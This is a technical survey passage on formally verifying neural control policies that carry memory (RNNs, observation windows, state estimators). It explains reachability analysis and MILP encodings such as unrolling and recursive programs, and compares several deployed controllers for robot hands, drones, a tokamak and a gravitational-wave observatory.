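# Formal verification of neural control policies that have memory

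## Policies with memory and what verifying them requires

A control policy, or controller, maps observations of a physical system to control actions. The physical system, such as a pendulum, an aircraft, or a patient on a course of drugs, is called the plant, as is a mathematical model that stands in for it. Engineers usually judge a trained neural network policy by simulation, where each run covers one starting state and one sequence of disturbances. In formal verification, an engineer chooses a set of starting states and a property, such as a drone staying at least a metre above the ground for the next 20 control steps, and a program tries to prove that the property holds from every state in the set.

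Most verification programs handle only policies without memory. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) covers the usual setting, in which a network receives the current measurement and returns an action, so the plant's next state depends only on its present state and bounded noise. Many trained controllers instead choose actions from the history of their observations, so they can act differently in the same plant state if the histories differ.

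### Policies with and without memory

A feedforward policy computes an action u = f(o) from the current observation o alone, so the same observation always produces the same action. The function f is a neural network made of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The most common nonlinear function in verification is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

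A recurrent policy computes (u, h′) = r(o, h), where h is the hidden state, a list of numbers that the network carries from one time step to the next, and h′ is its updated value. In a plain recurrent neural network (RNN), one layer combines h and o into h′, and another turns h′ into the output u. LSTM and GRU networks add learned gates that control what the network keeps, overwrites and outputs. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, suggests viewing an RNN as an automaton with infinitely many states, in which each input updates the hidden state.

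Memory can also sit outside the network. A feedforward network can take an observation window as input, which contains the last k observations and often the last few actions. Alternatively, a separate state estimator can infer the plant's state from the measurements and pass its estimate to the policy. The classic estimator is the Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from a model of the plant, then corrects the prediction using the difference between the expected and actual measurements. Even if the policy network is feedforward, the controller as a whole has memory because the filter keeps its estimate from one step to the next.

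Engineers want policies with memory when the sensors reveal only part of the plant's state, a condition called partial observability. For example, a single camera image of a swinging pendulum shows its angle but not its speed, while two images taken a known time apart show both. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, describe the general condition as one where the latest observation and action are not enough to predict what comes next and the earlier history adds information. An optimal policy then needs a summary of that history that keeps everything relevant to the decision. Recurrent networks learn an approximate version of such a summary, according to *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026).

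Memory can greatly improve a policy's performance when observations are incomplete. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) tested this in a simulated drug-dosing task. A memoryless policy trained with the algorithm TD3 scored 367.7 on average when it saw the full state and −49.8 when its observations were incomplete and noisy. The standard deviation over ten training runs rose from 7.2 to 252.2. Recurrent policies did substantially better under the same restriction. However, benchmark gains do not always come from remembering. Tao and colleagues found that on some simulated walking robots, an RNN that saw only positions outperformed a memoryless policy that saw everything, which missing information cannot explain. An engineer therefore has reason to check whether a task needs memory before building a controller that must be verified.

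### One map on the joint state

Let the plant move according to x′ = p(x, u) and let the sensors report o = g(x). Substituting the policy into the plant gives a single map:

F(x, h) = (p(x, u), h′), where (u, h′) = r(g(x), h).

The joint state (x, h) combines the plant's state x with the controller's memory h. For a controller that stores a window of observations, h is those observations, and for one that uses an estimator, h is the estimate. For a memoryless policy, h is empty and the map acts on plant states alone. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) uses this joint state, and also allows several controllers at once and several possible next plant states, to represent wind and other disturbances.

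A toy loop shows why h has to be there. The plant is a position x that the sensor reports exactly, and each action shifts it: x′ = x + u. The policy stores the latest observation and drives the plant back to the position it had stored before, so u = h − o and h′ = o. Two runs can then meet at the same position and part again:

- position 1, hidden state 0: the action is −1 and the next position is 0;
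- position 1, hidden state 2: the action is +1 and the next position is 2.

On the joint state, F(x, h) = (h, x), so each step swaps the position and the memory. A plant that starts at position 1 with an empty memory (h = 0) therefore alternates between 1 and 0 forever. An engineer who ignored the memory and set h = 0 at every step would miss this. The next position would be x + (0 − x) = 0 for every x, which looks like a proof that the plant reaches 0 in one step and stays there. The argument fails because the memory holds 1 after the first step.

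An argument over plant states becomes valid if it allows, at each position, every action that any hidden state might produce, but it is then usually too pessimistic to prove much. Everett and colleagues criticize some methods for memoryless policies for the same reason. Those methods first bound the possible actions and then apply the extreme ones at every state, although the real controller would hardly ever do so. The relation between state and action carries much of the information in a control loop, and when the policy has memory, the relation between the plant state x and the hidden state h matters just as much.

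The drawback of the joint state is its size. Two numbers, an angle and a speed, describe a pendulum's motion. If the policy controlling the pendulum has a recurrent layer of 32 units, the verifier has to reason about sets in 34 dimensions.

### What the memory holds at the start

A claim about a recurrent policy is incomplete unless it specifies the initial hidden state. Bollig includes this state in the network's definition, so the same weights with a different initial state count as a different network. Most proofs set the initial state to zero. For example, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, assume that all initial hidden states are zero and remark that their method extends easily to other values. Hosseini and colleagues allow a set of initial hidden states as well as a set of initial plant states.

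Zero is the right initial memory for a controller that has just been switched on or reset, but not for a claim such as "whenever the vehicle enters this region, it stays clear of the wall", because by then the controller has been running and its memory depends on the approach. In the toy loop, every run that starts with a position between 0 and 1 and an empty memory keeps its position between 0 and 1. A proof that assumes zero initial memory does not cover a run in which someone moves the plant from 2 to 1 while the controller is running, because the memory still holds 2 and the plant returns to 2 at the next step.

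A verifier can soundly check a controller in mid-operation in two ways. If it can read the controller's memory at that moment, it can start from the actual value, a single point that adds little computation. A proof made in advance instead needs a set that contains every hidden state the controller could have reached by then, and finding such a set is itself a verification problem. Some architectures provide a crude set without further analysis. A tanh unit always outputs a number between −1 and 1, so a box with those bounds in every dimension contains every possible hidden state of a tanh layer. ReLU units have no upper bound on their output, so they don't provide such a box. A crude box also includes many combinations of plant state and memory that no real run produces, and any of these may appear unsafe and block the proof.

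### Properties, reachable sets and kinds of guarantee

The reachable set after t steps contains every joint state that the loop can be in at that time, from any permitted start. Applying F to every state in the set at step t gives the set at step t + 1. In the toy loop, if the starting position is between 0 and 1 and the memory starts at zero, the reachable set after one step consists of all states with position 0 and memory between 0 and 1.

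A bounded property, such as "the position stays at or below 1 for the next 10 steps", covers a fixed number of steps called the horizon. An unbounded property, such as "the position never exceeds 1", has no time limit. Hosseini and colleagues express both in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "at the next step", "always" and "eventually". They prove that an algorithm can decide whether any bounded property holds when the network, plant and starting sets are piecewise linear, meaning that linear inequalities describe them case by case. No algorithm can decide every unbounded property. For a bounded property, the number of variables in the problem to be solved grows only in proportion to the horizon, but the solving time can grow much faster.

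Some unbounded properties can still have short proofs. An inductive invariant is a set of joint states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. In the toy loop, the square where x and h both lie between 0 and 1 is an inductive invariant, because it contains every starting state and swapping x and h keeps both in that range. The position therefore never exceeds 1.

Exact reachable sets often take too much computation, so tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains the true one and may be larger. The square just described over-approximates the toy loop's one-step reachable set, which is only one edge of the square. A proof that the larger set contains no unsafe states also holds for the true set, which lies inside it. If the larger set does contain an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, because no real run may ever reach that state.

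A sound method never certifies a false property. Declaring a policy safe because it passed a thousand simulations is unsound, since it may fail the next one. A complete method always decides whether the property holds. Soundness alone does not make a method useful, because a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound even though it never decides whether a property holds.

A verification result applies to the model the tool analyses. The tools often require a piecewise-linear model of the plant, but the dynamics of real plants include sines, products and friction. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) bounds each nonlinear function above and below with piecewise-linear functions, so the model includes all of the true plant's behaviour and a proof about the model also holds for the plant. If an engineer instead replaces a sine with a close-fitting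 curve, the proof covers only the curve, and someone still has to account for the difference between the two.

### Bounds and case distinctions

Most verification of ReLU networks relies on two techniques. One is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds layer by layer and, for a recurrent policy, one time step after another. If x lies between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, and its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The arithmetic is fast, but the bounds are often loose.

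*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual way to classify ReLUs by the same bounds. A unit is active if its lower bound is above zero, inactive if its upper bound is at or below zero, and unstable otherwise. For x between 0 and 1, a unit with input 2x + 1 is active and passes its input on unchanged. A unit with input 2x − 1 is unstable because its input can be negative or positive, so an exact method has to consider both cases.

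A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can represent the two cases exactly. It is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable ReLU with input z between −1 and 2 and output y, one extra variable d, restricted to 0 or 1, is enough:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 2d, y ≤ z + 1 − d.

The constraints force y = z when d = 1 and y = 0 when d = 0. To check that a position stays at or below 1, the solver searches for the largest position that satisfies the constraints for the network, plant and starting set, and compares it with 1.

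Verification is hard because the number of cases can grow exponentially. The problem is easy once every unstable unit is fixed to one case, but U unstable units have up to 2 to the power U combinations, so 20 units can produce about a million. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes this worst-case growth for methods that split unstable units one by one. Memory increases the count because each recurrent unit appears again at every time step. A recurrent layer of 32 ReLU units over 10 steps contributes 320 ReLUs to the problem, and each one that the bounds don't settle needs its own 0-or-1 variable.

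Leading tools therefore combine the techniques. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), all the top tools in the field's recent annual competitions pair fast bound propagation with branch-and-bound, a search that splits a problem into cases only where the bounds leave it undecided. Hosseini and colleagues similarly use bounds to settle as many ReLUs as they can before calling a MILP solver. In principle a MILP method is both sound and complete, but *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes such methods only as "claimed" to be both, because the solvers may contain heuristics that break soundness.

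### How over-approximation error feeds on itself

In a recurrent network, a loose bound becomes the starting point of the next step, whereas in a feedforward network it passes through the remaining layers only once. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate the effect with a network of three ReLUs, whose inputs a and b may take any values between 0 and 1 at each step. Two units compute ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a + b). The third holds the memory m, which starts at 0 and is updated at each step to ReLU(m + ReLU(b − a) − ReLU(a + b)).

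Because b − a can never exceed a + b, the difference ReLU(b − a) − ReLU(a + b) is never positive, and the memory stays at 0. Bound propagation misses this because it treats the two units as if they had separate inputs. It places ReLU(b − a) between 0 and 1 and ReLU(a + b) between 0 and 2, so it bounds their difference between −2 and 1 and allows the memory to rise by 1 at every step. Its upper bounds on the memory after one, two and three steps are therefore 1, 2 and 3. If the property is that the memory is at most 2 after three steps, bound propagation returns "unknown", while a MILP, which keeps the shared inputs, proves it.

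How fast the error grows depends on the recurrent weight, which is 1 in this network, because each step multiplies the existing error by that weight. With a weight of 2, the upper bounds would be 1, 3, 7, 15, and with a weight of ½ they would level off below 2. The true value would be 0 in every case.

Here each step at least takes a new input from the same range. In a closed loop that range can grow, because a loose bound on the action loosens the bound on the plant's state, which loosens the bounds on the next observation and hidden state. In the toy loop, suppose the position x and memory h both start between 0 and 1. The action u = h − x then lies between −1 and 1, so simple interval arithmetic puts the next position, x + u, between −1 and 2. The bounds widen to −3 and 4 after the second step and to −8 and 9 after the third, although the true position always stays between 0 and 1. They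 widen only because interval arithmetic treats the x in the action and the x it is added to as independent.

Keeping the formula instead of the numbers fixes this example, because x + (h − x) simplifies to h. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) uses the same idea to distinguish concrete from symbolic reachability analysis. Concrete analysis computes a set at each step and starts the next step from that set alone, which typically adds uncertainty every time. Symbolic analysis treats several steps as one larger problem and so preserves the relations between them, but the larger problem is harder to solve, which makes scalability the main obstacle.

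Error in the computed reachable set is harder to control when the state has many dimensions. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) deals with controllers that compute each action by gradient descent, whose working variables form a digital state alongside the physical one. Its method limits error by replacing the description of the reachable set with a simpler one from time to time. This helps in a few dimensions but introduces significant error of its own in many, so the method simplifies the physical and digital parts separately.

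## Which deployed controllers carry memory, and in what form

Memory complicates verification in practice only if controllers on real hardware have it. Papers on learned control can be confusing on this point because many describe two networks. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network that predicts future reward to guide the actor's training. Only the actor runs on the machine, so a verifier can ignore an LSTM in the critic.

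The eight controllers compared here control robot hands, a walking robot, drones, a fusion experiment and a gravitational-wave observatory. Four date from 2025 or 2026.

### Recurrent networks

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes OpenAI's policy for turning a block to a requested orientation in the fingers of a robot hand. The policy consists of a ReLU layer followed by an LSTM, and it issues new joint targets about 12 times a second. It receives the fingertip positions, the block's position and the rotation still needed, but not its past actions. The training simulator drew new masses, friction coefficients and motor strengths for every episode (domain randomisation), so the policy could benefit from inferring the physics of the current episode. Its hidden state does carry such information. After five seconds of simulated handling,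 the hidden state predicted whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg with a single, much smaller recurrent policy. The policy has 2,084 parameters and a GRU layer with 16 hidden units. Its 22 inputs are the drone's position, orientation and velocities, and the previous command to each of the four motors. A linear function of the hidden state predicts the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio well (R² = 0.949), although the network was not trained to estimate it.

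The hidden state resets whenever the pilot activates the policy, even in mid-air at 4.5 m/s, so a proof that starts from a fixed initial hidden state would match how people use this controller. Proving properties over a full flight is harder. Eschmann and colleagues trained the controller on sequences of 500 steps, or five seconds, but repeatedly flew it until the battery was empty, which took several minutes, or more than ten thousand steps.

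Besides the GRU, the control loop has memory in the drones' state estimators, such as Kalman filters, which supply some or all of the policy's measurements. On some drones with simpler estimators, the policy caused slow vertical oscillations. Eschmann and colleagues reproduced them in simulation by delaying the velocity signal by 10 to 30 milliseconds, and they report that such details matter especially for policies with internal state. A proof based on a plant model without the delay could miss the oscillations. Irregular timing is also common on hardware. *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026) reports that in real flights its system dropped 30.5% of the video frames it received, though the drone still reached its goal in 21 of 25 attempts.

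### Observation windows

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) divides the controller of a four-legged walking robot into two networks. The base policy is a feedforward network that runs 100 times a second. It receives the robot's current state (30 numbers), the previous action (12 numbers) and an 8-number summary of conditions such as friction and payload. An adaptation module computes this summary about ten times a second from the last 50 states and actions, a half-second window of 50 × 42 = 2,100 numbers. The module is mainly a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at successive positions along the window.

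The base policy uses each summary for about ten steps, but the number can vary because the two networks run without a common clock. The controller's memory thus includes the latest summary as well as the window. Kumar and colleagues also considered a single policy that takes the whole history directly, but it walked unnaturally in simulation and could run at only 10 Hz on the robot's computer.

*Multitask Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Attitude Stabilization and Tracking using Graph Policy* (2025) transfers this design to a drone. The policy runs at about 400 Hz and the adapter at 4 Hz, so each summary stays in use for about 100 steps. The experimenters switched off the rotors in flight for one to three seconds before the policy took over, and it righted the drone in all 13 trials. Lee and colleagues' 2020 walking policy for the ANYmal robot also acts on a sequence of observations.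 Eschmann and colleagues describe it as a sequence model that learned from a teacher with access to terrain details.

The LIGO Livingston Observatory, which detects gravitational waves with lasers and suspended mirrors, has also used a controller with a window of past readings. Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, gave a neural network sole control of one of the mirrors' tilting motions. The small feedforward network's first layer is a dilated convolution, which combines inputs spaced apart in time and so covers a long stretch with few weights. Its only input is one sensor signal, so the convolution must run over past readings.

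The controller needs a history of readings for this task because it has to counter motion below about 3 Hz while adding almost no noise between 10 and 30 Hz, and it can't determine a frequency from a single reading. In the 10–30 Hz band, the network reduced control noise more than thirtyfold compared with the usual linear controller. The linear controller is a filter, so it also has memory, as control loops did before neural networks existed.

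The most recent of the eight controllers rotates a cube in a robot hand using only the hand's joint sensors. These sensors do not measure the cube directly, so *Learning Robust Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation from Joint Sensors with Proprioceptive Transformer* (2026) infers the cube's state from a window of past readings. It uses a transformer, which computes how much weight to give each time step.

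### Feedforward policies with and without an estimator

The racing drone Swift won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions with a policy whose only memory is its previous action. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes the policy as a feedforward network with two layers of 128 units. Of its 31 inputs, 15 describe the drone's estimated state, 12 the corners of the next gate and 4 the previous action.

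The rest of Swift's memory is in its state estimator. A commercial tracking camera combines images with inertial measurements to estimate the drone's motion, but the estimate drifts badly at high speed. A second network finds the gates in the images, and a Kalman filter uses these detections to correct the estimated position. The filter's state has six numbers: the drift in each of three directions and its rate of change in each. A tool for memoryless policies could analyse the small policy network alone, but the result would hold only for an assumed range of estimation errors. A proof about the whole loop would also have to cover the filter and the camera's internal estimator.

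The controller for TCV, a Swiss tokamak (a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields), is the clearest example of a deployed policy without memory. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) describes a feedforward policy with 266,280 parameters that sets the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. It takes magnetic and electrical current measurements and the experiment's targets as input, and has no hidden state or observation window. It also replaces the separate real-time estimate of the plasma's shape that conventional controllers use.

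Degrave and colleagues recognise that the plasma is only partially observable, so memory could help a controller. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026), which presents a newer controller tested on the same machine, also analyses the task as partially observable. Degrave's policy had to be simple because it had only 50 microseconds to compute each action. Some plasma properties settled slightly away from their targets. Degrave and colleagues suggest a recurrent policy as a possible remedy, but warn that it could adapt too closely to the simulator and fail on the real machine.

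Even with this policy, the control loop has some memory, because a low-pass filter smooths each sensor reading using earlier ones before passing it to the network. Degrave and colleagues modeled this stage in their simulator as a time delay with noise. A verifier would have to account for it, but could treat it as part of the plant.

### Memory used only in training

The TCV controller relied on memory during training. Its critic contained an LSTM layer of 256 units and had 718,337 parameters. When Degrave and colleagues replaced it with a feedforward critic about the size of the actor, training produced a notably worse policy. Widening the feedforward critic to 1,024 units, which gave it about 3.4 million parameters, did not close the gap. The benefit therefore came mainly from recurrence, not the critic's size. Buchli and colleagues also used an LSTM critic to train the LIGO controller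 and left it out of the deployed system.

A recurrent critic doesn't always help. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained two feedforward policies for the robot hand, one with an LSTM critic and one with a feedforward critic. On the real hand, the policies achieved medians of 3.5 and 3 consecutive successful rotations, respectively. Memory matters less in a critic when the simulator gives it information that the actor cannot measure, as it did here. The critic in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) also receives such information, including exact measurements and the rates at which plasma properties change, while the actor receives only noisy sensor signals.

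In some controllers, only the actor has memory. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a 64-unit GRU in the policy with a feedforward critic. The GRU infers the drone's velocity and displacement from the take-off point, because the policy has no explicit state estimate. Eschmann and colleagues trained their recurrent drone policy to imitate 1,000 memoryless teachers. Each teacher had learned to fly one simulated drone, so it didn't have to identify the drone in flight.

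### What happens without the memory

Andrychowicz and colleagues measured how memory affected performance on the real hand by counting successful rotations in a row, up to 50. Over ten trials, the LSTM policy achieved a median of 13 (range 1 to 50), compared with 3.5 (range 0 to 15) for the better feedforward policy. The feedforward policies often got stuck and ran out of time. The size of the gap is uncertain because the team tested the policies at different times, and repairs to the hand often changed its behaviour. The LSTM policy also did better in simulation, though with only one training run per design.

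When Andrychowicz and colleagues trained policies without domain randomisation, feedforward and LSTM policies learned the simulated task equally fast and equally well. So the observations were enough to control a hand and block with fixed physics, and memory helped when the physics varied. A proof that assumes one mass and one friction coefficient would not cover the variation that makes memory useful here.

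For the walking robot, Kumar and colleagues compared several versions in simulation:

| Version of the controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| With the adaptation module | 73.5% |
| Same base policy, module removed | 52.1% |
| Policy trained without the summary of conditions | 62.4% |
| Policy given the true summary of conditions | 76.2% |

Removing the module lowers performance by 21 percentage points, but this overstates the value of memory because the base policy had learned to rely on the missing input. The gain is about 11 points over the policy trained without that input, which is a fairer comparison. Half a second of history therefore provided most of the benefit of knowing the true conditions. The two versions without the module or the summary still received the previous action, so neither was entirely memoryless.

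On the real robot, Kumar and colleagues ran up to five trials per task. With the module, the robot could carry 12 kg, about its own weight, with a high success rate. Without it, the robot rarely fell but stopped moving forward when the payload exceeded 8 kg. The robot still walked successfully on a wooden floor without the module, so whether it needed memory depended on the conditions.

The 2026 robot-hand study compares ways of processing the history, not policies with and without memory. On the real hand, the transformer turned the cube at 9.33 revolutions per minute, an LSTM at 7.00 and a feedforward network at 5.08. Each result comes from three one-minute trials with a single cube, so the ranking may not hold for other objects.

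No comparable test isolates the effect of memory in the recurrent drone policy, but Eschmann and colleagues did compare that policy with one trained specifically for the Crazyflie, a 35 g drone. On a fast figure-eight, the specialised policy had an average tracking error of 0.17 m and the recurrent policy 0.19 m, but the recurrent policy also flies other drones without retraining. Eschmann and colleagues also cite a memoryless policy that flew two quadrotors with thrust-to-weight ratios of about 5.8 and 11.0, so recurrence is not the only way to cover different drones.

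### Which form is most common

| Controller | Policy on the hardware | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hand, Andrychowicz and colleagues | LSTM | Hidden state |
| Walking robot, Kumar and colleagues | Feedforward, with an adaptation module | Window of 50 states and actions |
| Tokamak, Degrave and colleagues | Feedforward | None in the policy |
| Racing drone, Kaufmann and colleagues | Feedforward | State estimator, previous action |
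| Ten quadrotors, Eschmann and colleagues | GRU with 16 units | Hidden state, state estimator, previous action |
| Observatory mirrors, Buchli and colleagues | Feedforward, with a convolutional first layer | Window of sensor readings |
| Quadcopter, *Multitask Reinforcement Learning* | Graph network, with an RMA adapter | Recent history, through the adapter |
| Robot hand, *Proprioceptive Transformer* | Transformer | Window of joint-sensor readings |

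Seven of the eight controllers have memory. Observation windows are the most common form, with four cases if the quadcopter's adapter is included. Two controllers have recurrent policies, and Swift relies mainly on its state estimator. These counts don't measure how common each form is in general, because the eight are prominent or well-documented systems and the quadcopter borrows the walking robot's design. Still, a verifier limited to recurrent networks would probably miss many controllers with memory. Both recurrent policies use gated networks, so a method for plain RNNs would cover neither.

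## Unrolling a recurrent policy over a fixed number of steps

Over a fixed number of steps, a recurrent policy performs a finite calculation. Unrolling writes that calculation out as one feedforward network, which tools built for memoryless networks can analyse, but this network is much larger than the original. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, used unrolling to verify a recurrent policy in closed loop with its plant, and knew of no earlier method that could. Later methods still turn the problem into a mixed-integer program, but with far fewer variables.

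### Copying the network once per step

Akintunde and colleagues consider a plain RNN with one recurrent layer of ReLUs and an initial hidden state of zero. At each step the layer computes h′ = ReLU(Wh + Vo), where W and V are weight matrices, and an output layer turns h′ into the action. Substituting the formula into itself gives the hidden state after three observations:

h₃ = ReLU(W ReLU(W ReLU(V o₁) + V o₂) + V o₃).

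The right-hand side is a feedforward network with three layers, all using the same weights, that takes the three observations together as its input. Akintunde and colleagues prove that the unrolled network produces exactly the same output as the RNN for every sequence of the chosen length.

A feedforward network receives its whole input at the first layer, but the calculation does not use o₃ until the third layer. The two versions of the construction differ in what they carry forward until then. "Input on start" multiplies every observation by V in the first layer and carries the results forward. "Input on demand" carries the raw observations forward and multiplies each one by V in the layer that uses it. The carried numbers can be negative, so the units that carry them must pass them on unchanged instead of applying a ReLU.

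Both versions compute the same function, but their sizes differ. Suppose a policy has 16 hidden units and observes two numbers, a pendulum's angle and angular velocity. In each layer, an observation that the policy has not yet processed takes up 16 units with input on start and two with input on demand. For eight observations, the first layer has 8 × 16 = 128 units with input on start and 16 + 7 × 2 = 30 with input on demand.

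### The mixed-integer program

In a closed loop, the second observation depends on the first action, so a verifier can't treat the observations as free inputs. RNSVerify, the tool that Akintunde and colleagues built, therefore puts the whole loop into one MILP. The program contains linear constraints for:

- the set of starting states;
- the sensors, which give the observation o at each step from the plant's state x;
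- the unrolled policy, which gives each action from all observations so far;
- the plant, which gives the next state from the current state and action;
- a violation of the property.

The solver looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any such values describe a complete run from a permitted start to a violation, and the tool returns that run as a counterexample. If none exist, no run violates the property. The method is therefore sound and complete for bounded properties, provided the policy, sensors, plant and starting set are all piecewise linear.

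RNSVerify can check whether a condition holds after exactly k steps, or whether the plant reaches a goal within k steps and satisfies a second condition until then. To check the second kind of property, the tool extends the program one step at a time and keeps only the runs that have not yet reached the goal. The property is true if no runs remain, and false if a remaining run breaks the second condition or if any run remains after k steps.

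The proof of completeness assumes exact arithmetic, which MILP solvers do not use. Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues introduced the method for memoryless policies in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (2018). They acknowledge there that rounding could in theory produce invalid results, although they saw none in their tests.

The program grows quickly because the verifier needs an action at every step. At step t, RNSVerify adds a new unrolled network of length t, which recalculates the hidden state from the first observation onwards. Eight steps therefore require 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the recurrent layer, although the policy updates its hidden state only eight times. Each unrolled network also needs units to carry observations until they are used. As a result, the variable counts reported by Akintunde and colleagues grow with the cube of the number of steps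 in both versions. In the 2018 program for a memoryless pendulum policy, the count grew linearly, by about 973 variables per step.

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) gives a lower node count for a single unrolled network, with n memory units adding (t − 1)n nodes over t steps. It still describes unrolling as practical only for small networks and few steps, because verification becomes exponentially harder as the network grows.

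### The pendulum test

Akintunde and colleagues tested RNSVerify on a policy meant to keep a simulated pendulum upright. The policy had 16 hidden units and could push left or right with a force of fixed size. The pendulum started between vertical and π/64 radians (about 3°) to the right, with an angular velocity of up to 0.3 radians per second, also to the right. They checked whether the pendulum would be no more than ε to the left of vertical after n steps. They tried four values of ε, from π/70 to π/10, on a computer with an Intel i5 processor and 4 GB of memory.

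| Steps | Variables, input on start | Variables, input on demand | Seconds, input on start | Seconds, input on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 273 | 0.01–0.07 | 0.004–0.01 |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 | 0.4–7.2 | 0.2–5.4 |
| 7 | 8,171 | 3,915 | 54–208 | 0.5–32 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 240–693 | 0.7 |

The ranges cover the four values of ε. Input on demand was faster in every case from step 4 onwards, and hundreds of times faster at step 8. The difference in size probably explains much of the speedup.

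Akintunde and colleagues conclude that the tool "scales well with the number of steps", but the 0.7 seconds at step 8 is weak evidence for that. With input on demand and ε = π/10, the solving time rises from 0.004 seconds at step 1 to 32 seconds at step 7, then falls to 0.7 seconds at step 8. The times for the other three values of ε also drop suddenly, and the drop comes earlier for smaller ε. The times probably drop because the policy lets the pendulum fall, which makes the property false. The solver then needs to find only one failing run, whereas proving the property requires ruling out all of them. For ε = π/70 the drop comes at step 3, where the tool found a failing run in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest and the policy pushes it left three times in a row.

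If this explanation is right, the longest proof with input on demand covered seven steps and took 32 seconds. Each step of this pendulum model lasts 0.05 seconds, so seven steps cover 0.35 seconds of motion.

### Reusing the previous hidden state

An eight-step program does not need 36 copies of the policy, because the hidden state at step 7 contains everything the policy needs from the first seven observations. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) makes the hidden state a variable in the MILP and calculates each new value from the previous one. This recursive MILP therefore needs one copy of the policy per step. It also handles policies with several recurrent layers and plants with more than one possible next state.

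In terms of the joint state (x, h), the recursive program starts with variables x₀ and h₀, restricted to their starting sets. For each step t it adds new variables x_t and h_t and the constraint

(x_t, h_t) = F(x_{t−1}, h_{t−1}),

where F is the map that combines policy and plant. If one step of F needs m variables, t steps need at most (t + 1)m. For the 16-unit pendulum policy, eight steps require 8 × 16 = 128 recurrent ReLUs, compared with 36 × 16 = 576 in RNSVerify's unrolled networks, even before counting the units that carry observations.

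The recursive program describes exactly the same runs as the unrolled one, so it is also sound and complete for bounded properties. It has fewer variables, but its worst-case solving time is still exponential. Hosseini and Lomuscio published the method as a three-page abstract without experiments, so its timings come from a later comparison by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti.

### Using bounds before calling the solver

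In that later work, Hosseini and colleagues first try bound propagation through time, which takes less computation than the recursive MILP. It carries lower and upper bounds on the joint state through F, one step at a time, up to the horizon. If every state within the final bounds satisfies the property, the property is proved. Otherwise, the tool uses the recursive MILP.

The published algorithm runs its final check only at the corner where every number is at its lowest and the corner where every number is at its highest. This is enough for a limit on a single number, such as a tilt angle, but not for a property such as x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.5. If both numbers lie between 0 and 1, the difference is 0 at both corners but 1 at the point (1, 0). A sound implementation must check the corner where the difference is largest.

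Even when the bounds do not prove the property, they make the MILP easier to solve. The tool replaces each active ReLU with its input and each inactive one with zero, so only the unstable ones need a 0-or-1 variable. Hosseini and colleagues call this adaptive splitting.

The three-ReLU network from the first section shows how the two techniques work together. Its inputs a and b lie between 0 and 1, and its memory m changes at each step to ReLU(m + ReLU(b − a) − ReLU(a + b)). The true value of m is always 0, but interval arithmetic raises the upper bound by 1 per step, so it can prove that m is at most 2 after two steps but not after three. (One passage in the paper gives the limit as 3.)

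Tighter bounds delay this failure but don't prevent it. Linear bound propagation, which Hosseini and colleagues also allow, replaces an unstable ReLU with straight-line bounds. Since b − a lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(b − a) is at most (b − a + 1)/2. Subtracting a + b leaves (1 − 3a − b)/2, which is at most ½. The upper bound on m now rises by ½ per step, so this method proves the property for up to four steps and fails at the fifth.

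Because a + b is never negative, adaptive splitting replaces ReLU(a + b) with a + b. The MILP for three steps then needs six binary variables instead of nine, and its maximum value for m is 0.

Bounds also help with ReLUs that remain unstable. A MILP solver usually begins by letting the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve but the answer less accurate. The constraints for each ReLU include a constant that must be at least as large as any value its input can take. The 2018 encoding, which RNSVerify reuses, sets this constant to a large number. Suppose a ReLU's input z, and therefore its true output, is 0. If the constant is 100, the fractional problem allows an output as high as 50. If bounds guarantee that z always lies between −1 and 2, tighter constraints can limit this output to at most ⅔, and the solver is likely to need fewer case distinctions.

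### The Lunar Lander comparison

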